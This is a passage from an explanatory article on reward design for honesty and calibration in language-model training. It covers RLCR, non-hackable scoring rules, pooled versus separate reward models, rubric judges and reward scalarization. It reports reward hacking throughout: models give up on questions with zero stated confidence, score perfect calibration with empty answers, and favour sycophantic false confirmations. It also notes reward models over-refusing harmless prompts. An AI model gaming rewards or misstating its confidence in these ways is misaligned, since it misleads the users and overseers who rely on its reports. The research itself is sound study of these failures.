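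The leftover $p(1-p)$ is a problem because it depends on the answer, and it is zero both for an answer that is certainly right and for one that is certainly wrong. A model that writes nonsense and states zero confidence therefore gets a perfect score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model collapsed to empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

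One way around this is to train only the confidence report, not the answer. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the Brier score to the tokens that express confidence, and cut the average calibration error of a small Llama model from 0.28 to 0.11 across five datasets. But a developer who also wants the answers to improve needs to reward correctness as well.

### Adding the two rewards

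Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

It may seem that a model could still do well by choosing questions to fail, trading away some correctness for perfect calibration. The expected reward shows why it can't:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

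The leftover term and the correctness reward combine into $p^2$, which depends only on the answer. The other term, $(q-p)^2$, is the penalty for misreporting confidence. An honest report reduces that penalty to zero, and an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model honestly states 0.6 confidence, it earns a reward of 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it claims certainty, the average drops to 0.20. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it gets 0.

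This depends on the penalty. Log loss, the other standard proper scoring rule, gives a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier penalty, the same honest 60% answer gets an average reward of about −0.07, which is lower than the 0 for a deliberate error. Doubling the Brier penalty causes a similar problem, because the expected reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

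| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, zero confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can learn to exploit the columns with negative numbers without planning to. If a few of its sampled answers to a hard question happen to be nonsense given with zero stated confidence, they score higher than the honest attempts, and GRPO makes such answers more common.

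Damani and colleagues work out exactly when the sum is safe. Write the reward as $\lambda c - S(q,c)$, where $S$ is any proper scoring penalty and $\lambda$ is the reward for being right. A better answer never lowers the expected reward if and only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The left side is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong after stating confidence $p$. It is largest when the stated confidence is very low. For the Brier score it is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For log loss it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite correctness reward is enough for every $p$.

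### What RLCR did to a 7-billion-parameter model

A proof that a strategy is best doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model had to reason, give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it, and state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

Their main training set was a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs for a third of the 20,000 questions and both for another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

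Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. A score of 0 is perfect. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
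|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with half credit for declining | 62.1 | 0.31 | 54.0 | 0.35 |
| Correctness − log loss | 59.5 | 0.07 | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. When the model was trained only on correctness, its stated confidence was 90% to 100% for nearly every answer. It was right 63% of the time, so constant certainty would produce a calibration error of 0.37.

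A model that is right 62% of the time could get a low calibration error by saying "62%" every time, without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR's model could partly tell them apart. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, it had stated more confidence in the right one about 69% of the time. The figure for the correctness-only model was 50%, the same as chance.

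An alternative is to train one model for correctness and have a second model estimate the confidence. This reduced the error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, close to RLCR's results, but it requires running two large models. Asking the correctness-only model to reflect on its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of RLCR's improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning.

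On unfamiliar questions, RLCR halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still large for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence. The model also gave contradictory answers on different attempts at the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

Training on 15,000 math problems gave similar results. On math, RLCR was about as accurate as correctness-only training (72.7% versus 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, it was slightly less accurate (50.9% versus 52.5%).

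For one variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model before the math training on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy outside math fell to 43.8%. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. They had first suspected that the fine-tuning made the model forget things. Adding a prompt instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in math training, so it is weak evidence on whether calibration and correctness conflict.

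RLCR also worked on two other small models. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA changed by no more than half a point, while its calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09. Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Rewards that a model can't exploit

In theory, the log-loss reward should favor deliberate errors, yet the model in the table kept most of its accuracy. Damani and colleagues produced the predicted collapse only in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to either predict the next one or answer −1 with zero confidence. With log loss, it learned to answer −1 nearly every time, while with the Brier penalty it kept predicting the next draw and was right 34.4% of the time.

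Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same failure on real datasets. They also generalized the theory to any pair of functions, with $f(q)$ the reward for a right answer at confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. They call a pair "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability:** more confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
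- **Proper scoring:** stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward.
- **Best effort:** with honest confidence, a better chance of being right gives a higher expected reward.

A weak version allows ties. Training only on correctness satisfies it because failing on purpose doesn't increase the model's reward, though stating its confidence honestly doesn't either.

Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth pair passes the weak version exactly when

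$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} \le 0 \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0),$$

where the values at 0 are limits as confidence approaches zero. The equation on the left guarantees proper scoring. The condition on the right guarantees best effort, for a reason that is easy to see. The slope of the honest expected reward is $f(q) - g(q)$, the difference between being right and being wrong at that confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, the difference is smallest at zero confidence, and a designer only has to check it there. RLCR passes with nothing to spare, because both values are 0. With a doubled Brier penalty, $f(0)$ is −1 and $g(0)$ is 0, so it fails.

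The theory also connects RLCR to the abstention rule of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine giving the model a whole series of quizzes, one for every threshold $t$, and reading a stated confidence of 0.6 as a decision to answer every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and decline the rest. If each quiz gets a weight of $2(1-t)$, the total reward is

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2 \ \text{ if wrong},$$

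which is the RLCR reward. Other weights give other non-hackable rewards. Tan and colleagues show that every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted series of this kind, plus constants that don't favor wrong answers.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on four datasets. The table shows accuracy on two of them: a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random from each question, and the math collection DeepMath-103K.

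| Reward | If right | If wrong | Non-hackable? | HotpotQA, easy (%) | HotpotQA, hard (%) | DeepMath, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | Weakly | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Brier alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log loss alone | $\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness − log loss | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | No | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
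| Correctness − 0.19 × log loss | $1+0.19\ln q$ | $0.19\ln(1-q)$ | Above $q = 1/203$ | 62.7 | 20.9 | 53.3 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | No | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | Yes | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Brier–log hybrid | $q$ | $q+\ln(1-q)$ | Yes | 61.1 | 19.2 | 33.1 |

On DeepMath, both log loss and the doubled Brier penalty wiped out accuracy even with a correctness reward. On HotpotQA, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because an honest attempt at a hard question is more likely to have a negative expected reward. Log loss reduced accuracy more, which also fits the theory, because an honest attempt needs a 65% chance of being right to break even under log loss, compared with 50% under the doubled penalty. By the end of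 training, some models were answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

This kind of selective failure is easy to miss because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model stops attempting the hardest questions.

The same faulty rewards did much less harm on the other two datasets. On the original HotpotQA, accuracy was 65.7% with correctness alone, 65.1% with the doubled penalty and 64.7% with log loss. This agrees with what Damani and colleagues saw. Passing a test on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe. Checking the formula mathematically is more useful here, since it takes a few minutes and covers every dataset.

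But the theory doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. The Brier–log hybrid meets all three conditions, so it creates no incentive to fail on purpose, but it still lost 20 points on easy DeepMath questions.

Non-hackable rewards can differ in which mistakes they penalize most. Tan and colleagues built two adjustable families of such rewards. One penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount, and the other penalizes it more. The trained models mostly leaned toward the error their reward penalized less. Correctness-only training produced the most overconfidence, and the hybrid produced among the least. A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably prefer a reward that leans toward underconfidence.

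### Agents that search the web

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that training a model to use tools can raise or lower its confidence, depending on the tool. They looked at questions that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong with or without tools. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, training the model to use a search engine raised its average confidence in these wrong answers from 88% to 95%. On a set of math problems, training it to run code lowered the average from 97% to 89%. The researchers suggest this is because code often fails visibly when something is wrong, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

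RLCR had problems with the search agents. The table gives results on Natural Questions, which was in the training data, and on a checked subset of SimpleQA, which wasn't.

| Model and reward | Natural Questions accuracy (%) | Calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, correctness only | 43.1 | 0.53 | 34.8 | 0.61 |
| 3B, RLCR | 22.3 | 0.09 | 21.2 | 0.03 |
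| 3B, RLCR with a third of the penalty | 44.5 | 0.31 | 35.8 | 0.20 |
| 3B, margin-separated | 45.5 | 0.30 | 36.6 | 0.19 |
| 7B, correctness only | 61.1 | 0.36 | 40.7 | 0.44 |
| 7B, RLCR | 65.2 | 0.22 | 24.4 | 0.05 |
| 7B, RLCR with a third of the penalty | 67.7 | 0.28 | 40.5 | 0.18 |
| 7B, margin-separated | 69.3 | 0.24 | 40.9 | 0.15 |

With RLCR, the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell by almost half. Its calibration was excellent, but a model can easily be well calibrated by giving up on a question and reporting zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. That seems odd at first, since RLCR is supposed to rule out reward hacking.

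Their explanation is that RLCR leaves no margin between right and wrong answers at zero confidence, since both earn 0. When the model states 5% confidence, being right earns only 0.10 more than being wrong. The proof still holds, because a model that stated its confidence honestly would gain from trying harder. But a model that starts out badly overconfident can raise its reward quickly by lowering its stated confidence. If that confidence gets stuck near zero, the model earns almost no extra reward for finding the right answer. This explanation fits the numbers, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause from others.

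Their fix, the margin-separated reward, gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

When $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, this reward is the ordinary correctness reward plus $\beta$ times the RLCR reward, and a model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. When they differ, the model can earn more by misstating its confidence. For example, if $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 43%.

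The margin-separated reward kept or improved accuracy for both models in the table and cut the calibration error substantially, though not as much as RLCR did. A third model, Qwen3-4B, stayed within half a point of its original accuracy on both datasets. Reducing the Brier penalty to a third also restores a margin and worked nearly as well. With code tools, the margin-separated reward lowered the calibration error on a standard math test from 0.15 to 0.06, but on problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard American competition, the error was still 0.52.

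### What the confidence number leaves out

All these rewards need a grader that can mark an answer right or wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that the grader's errors can affect the model's confidence. In effect, the model learns to predict how likely the grader is to accept the answer, and this matches the chance that the answer is true only when the grader is reliable. The methods also assume that each response contains one answer to be marked right or wrong. They don't suit a biography with forty claims, because readers can't tell from a single confidence score which claims to doubt.

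Some questions have no good answer to grade. If a prompt omits information needed to answer it, the model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better. People also don't usually talk in percentages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which is accurate but not useful.

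The experiments with these rewards trained only small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The algebra doesn't depend on model size, but Damani and colleagues suspect that how readily a model finds a loophole does.

A proper scoring rule is useful as a reward for honesty because it gives the model a reason to report its own expectation of being right, without anyone having to read its beliefs. But it covers only that report. It doesn't stop a model from claiming to have run a test that it skipped, for example, or make the answer itself honest. The model in the earlier example believes Galle found Neptune in 1864 but writes 1846 because it has learned which answer graders accept. If it also states 95% confidence, correctly expecting the grader to agree, RLCR gives it 0.9975 out of a maximum of 1.

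## One reward model for all criteria, or one for each

Developers usually rely on reward models to score qualities that have no answer key. A developer who cares about several such qualities can pool all the comparisons and train a single reward model on them, or train a separate reward model for each criterion. A third option, between these two, is one model with several output heads, which are small final layers that each turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score.

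### Labels that disagree

Anthropic's researchers faced this choice in 2022, when they collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one.

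The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is often the most harmless response and the least helpful.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, especially large ones. Raising the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that large models may learn to classify the request first and then score the response by the standard for that kind of request. The conflict seems specific to these two criteria, since adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce large models' accuracy on any of the three.

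Honesty had no dataset of its own, and the researchers didn't expect workers to check many facts. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. On a separate test, the largest reward model made three confident mistakes, all failures of honesty. In the worst one, it strongly favored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections over an admission of ignorance. Training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness wouldn't have fixed this, because the helpfulness labels already combined helpfulness with honesty.

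In *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on its chat models, Meta describes training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because it might be hard for a single model to do both well. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on the safety test, where the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

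The narrow gap on safety is less surprising because Meta's "separate" models shared some training. The helpfulness model's training data included safety comparisons, and a tenth of the safety model's data was about helpfulness. That tenth improved the safety model's accuracy, particularly when both responses were safe. Each model was still a specialist, so these scores don't show how one model trained on all the data would have done.

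Later reward models often score several attributes of an answer at once, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method. People or language models rate each attribute, and training minimizes the squared difference between those ratings and the model's predicted scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026) applies the idea to a model that handles images and text, with one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

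### What a pooled reward model learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, mood or instructions.

They prove that, with unlimited data, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. For a set of answers $\mathcal{A}$, the Borda count of answer $a$ is

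$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a rater drawn from the whole pool picks $a$ over $b$. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, or 0.5.

Suppose a user writes that Galle found Neptune in 1864, and two groups of raters compare four possible replies. One group judges by truth and the other by how much the user would like the reply. The table shows each group's ranking and the Borda counts for two ways of mixing their labels.

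| Reply | Rank by truth | Rank by approval | Borda count, equal groups | Borda count, 75% approval labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1846." | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| "Some time in the nineteenth century." | 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| "I'm not sure." | 3 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "Yes, 1864!" | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

When the two groups are the same size, the vague reply ranks highest, although neither group ranked it first. When approval labels make up more than two thirds of the data, the false confirmation ranks highest.

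Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the equal groups gives a score of about 0.53 to the vague reply, −0.53 to "I'm not sure", and 0 to both the correction and the false confirmation. A developer can't tell from the two zeros whether raters found those replies equally good or disagreed completely about them. With two separate reward models, the developer would have seen the disagreement and could have decided what to do about it.

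Pooling isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the pooled ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when the context matters much more for some answers than for others. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The comparisons record how many users object, but not how much the information is worth to the few who need it. Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no method can always recover average utility.

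Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They trained reward models on the helpfulness half, the harmlessness half, and both together. Then they used the models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
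|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmless only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Pooled | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Pooled, with cautious scoring | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The pooled model scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. A harmful response to a jailbreak is usually more "helpful" than a refusal, and a high score for helpfulness can outweigh a low score for harmlessness.

The last row uses a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The range tends to be wide when the two standards disagree about a response. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile) nearly halved the failures, even though the model never learned which standard each label followed. When the researchers ranked responses by the average score instead, the same model had a failure rate of 32.1%, worse than the ordinary pooled model. Training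 a separate model for each standard would make the conflict explicit, but only if someone had recorded which standard each label followed.

The ranges can also help a developer check whether a dataset mixes different standards. In one version of the method, the text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

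### Fifty-four small reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of mixed and separate training. It used six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Each was trained once on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, once on the harmless half, and once on both. Repeating every run with three random seeds gave 54 reward models, which were tested on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

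To measure how much a mixed model keeps of what the specialists can do, they define behavioral retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

If at least one specialist is right on 80 items and the mixed model is right on 48 of those, retention is 0.6. Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. On a factuality task, which tests whether a reward model can detect made-up claims and other errors, it was 0.400.

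We shouldn't expect a retention of 1, because the specialists' correct answers include lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random would retain about 0.5 on tasks with two possible answers and 0.25 on the factuality task, which has four. So 0.400 is poor but better than guessing. The table gives average accuracy on some of the tasks, along with retention.

| Task | Helpful (%) | Harmless (%) | Mixed (%) | Retention |
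|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, hard pairs | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.958 |
| LLMBar, misleading "neighbor" answers | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.238 |
| Factuality | 27.7 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 0.400 |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 | 0.426 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.864 |
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.677 |

AlpacaEval tests ordinary instruction-following, while the LLMBar task includes answers that look good but don't do what the user asked. The harmless models were trained on data about avoiding harm, yet they beat the helpful ones by about 50 points on the LLMBar task and by about 5 on factuality.

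Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. But their scores could also mean that the model learned to mark down eager, elaborate answers, without necessarily getting better at spotting falsehoods. Such a model would do well on a test designed to make those answers wrong, and badly on AlpacaEval, where the more impressive answer is usually better. The harmless models were right only 16% of the time on AlpacaEval, far below chance.

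The factuality result is also fragile. In the largest model, the order reversed, with the mixed version scoring 37.5%, the helpful one 35.7% and the harmless one 33.8%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds. Factuality retention was highest in that model, at 0.536.

The XSTest rows show a benefit of mixing that the retention score doesn't capture. This benchmark contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. The harmless specialists favored refusing nearly everything, and the helpful specialists favored answering nearly everything, so each averaged only about 52% across the two rows. The mixed models, the only ones trained on examples of both kinds of request, were much better at telling them apart and averaged 75%.

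In the SmolLM2 family, mixing also reduced accuracy less as the models got larger. On held-out data similar to its training data, the smallest mixed model was right 64.4% of the time, compared with just over 70% for the specialists. The largest mixed model was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% and 73.8% for the specialists. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, but the SmolLM2 result is consistent with what Anthropic saw in much larger models. Anthropic's researchers had also warned that alignment results from small models alone could be misleading.

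### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked inside the models for the cause of the conflict. A neuron is a small unit in the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. For each specialist, the researchers picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that specialist's kind of data.

They first tested whether these neurons mattered by ablating them (setting their activations to zero). In the harmless models, this cut accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, it cut accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. So the neurons supported one objective but partly interfered with the other.

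About half of the neurons in the two specialists' combined sets belonged to both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same spread across layers. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to either objective lowered it by about a point at most. With half of the neurons shared, the shared group was roughly twice as large as either objective-specific group, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

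These results show that the shared neurons matter, but not that the objectives compete over them. To test that, the researchers used activation patching. They copied the shared neurons' activations from each of the two specialists, one at a time, into the mixed model and recorded whether its accuracy on each task rose or fell. A task scored +1 if the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions.

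On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the same neurons seem to carry conflicting information in the two specialists. On helpfulness tasks, the average was −0.04, which is too close to zero to show much, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The evidence for competition therefore comes mainly from eight harmlessness tasks.

None of the 54 models was trained with honesty as a separate objective, and all the training data came from one collection. The study also didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot. Its results are good evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness can interfere with each other in small models. They are a reason to check whether honesty suffers in the same way, but don't show that it does.

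### When sharing helps

Zhang and colleagues found a case where joint training clearly helped. They gave a 2-billion-parameter model two heads that shared the rest of the network. One head learned to score overall preference from ordinary comparisons. The other learned to score attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity from detailed ratings, which are scarcer.

To test it, they generated up to 405 responses per prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and had a larger reward model grade the choice. The prompts came from a different source than the training data. Training the two reward models separately and combining their scores did worse on this test than using overall preference alone, because the attribute model was too weak. Joint training beat both, and it worked about as well when the researchers used only the overall preference head's score, so the attribute ratings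 seem to have improved the network that both heads shared.

Their theoretical explanation assumes that attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference. That is reasonable for coherence and correctness in ordinary answers, but not for Anthropic's two datasets, since a model trained on one did worse than chance on the other. Honesty could fit this assumption or violate it. When a model can answer correctly, the true reply is usually also the helpful one, but when it can't, the honest reply is "I don't know", and raters may well prefer a confident, made-up answer.

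### Judging one criterion at a time

The same choice arises when a language model grades answers by a rubric. The model can give a separate verdict on each criterion or one score for the whole rubric (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026).

Separate verdicts on each criterion keep more information than a single overall verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can use the separate verdicts to work out which of two answers won, but can't recover those verdicts from the winner alone. If one criterion requires the right final answer and another requires supporting reasoning, separate verdicts show which one an answer failed.

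Another reason is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for unrelated qualities. For example, a judge might rate a well-written answer as more accurate than it is. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses judging one criterion at a time as its main method. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for the effect in 12 language models that graded essays. After adjusting for other influences, it found an average correlation of 0.26 between scores for different traits, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Compared with human raters, the judges showed as much halo or more under one method of analysis, but mostly less under another.

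In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used separate verdicts to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write fiction. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for that criterion was the share of comparisons it won. On one benchmark, the trained model's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time. Stories from a model trained with a single score for the whole rubric did so 57.5% of the time. But the new method also replaced absolute scores with comparisons and introduced the criteria gradually, so separate judging may explain only part of the improvement. Results on fiction are also weak evidence about honesty.

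Separate judging costs more, because each criterion can require its own request to the judge, but the total can still be small. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judging cost of about $12 for a 50-step training run with seven or eight criteria per prompt. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, cut the number of requests by predicting which criteria would best distinguish the current answers. Using half the criteria, their method had an average score across four datasets within 0.1 points of a standard method that judged all of them.

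In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) instead divided the grading by type of question. They trained models to answer questions about images, using rules to grade answers to questions with a known solution and a reward model to grade open-ended answers. They worried that a single reward model might favor a fluent description of a math problem over a correct one. Their best 3-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 9.5% across general and mathematical tasks. Rewards for length and format also contributed to that gain, and the researchers didn't test honesty.

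## Combining several scores into one reward

The training update needs a single number for each answer, however the developer obtains the scores for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. Researchers call combining the scores into this number scalarization. The simplest rule is to add the scores, but a developer can also multiply them, set a limit on one, or count one only when another is high enough. With the same scores, different rules can give the highest reward to different answers, and some rules protect honesty better than others.

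### Sums and products

With $r_m$ for the scores and $w_m$ for their weights, a weighted sum is

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y)$$

The main advantage of a weighted sum is convenience. It handles any number of scores, and the developer can change priorities by changing a weight. But a high enough score on one quality can make up for a complete lack of another. This does harm when a model can earn approval by giving up honesty, but not when the same behavior maximizes the whole sum and each of its goals, as in RLCR, the reward for correctness and calibration.

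Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 1 for honesty and 0.3 for approval, while an agreeable answer scores 0 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.5 on each score, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.65 to 0.45. If the weights add up to 1, the agreeable answer gets the higher reward once the weight on honesty falls below 0.375.

Multiplying the scores removes the exchange rate at the extremes, because an answer that gets 0 on either score gets 0 overall. OpenAI used a product in the safety training of GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*:

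$$r = r_{\text{help}} \cdot r_{\text{safe}}, \qquad r_{\text{help}},\, r_{\text{safe}} \in [0,1]$$

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully follows the content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline cases. An answer can earn the helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

OpenAI's earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For example, o3 gave full details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused when a reworded version sounded more suspicious. When the reward is the product of the scores, the best answer is the most helpful one that stays within the policy, whatever the user's intent.

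To test the new approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior and rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But the new safety training also included different examples for fine-tuning, and no model in the study used a weighted sum of the same two scores. The results therefore support the new safety training as a whole, but don't show how much multiplying the scores contributed.

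In the business plan example, multiplying honesty by approval gives the frank answer 0.3 and the agreeable one 0. This works only if the honesty grader is strict. If it gives the agreeable answer 0.4 for honesty because a few sentences are sincere, that answer scores 0.36 and wins. Multiplying can also penalize unwelcome truths too heavily, since an honest answer with no approval scores 0, the same as a lie. OpenAI avoided a similar problem by counting a well-explained refusal as helpful. A developer who multiplies honesty by helpfulness would likewise need a grader that gives credit for a useful "I don't know".

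### Limits and thresholds

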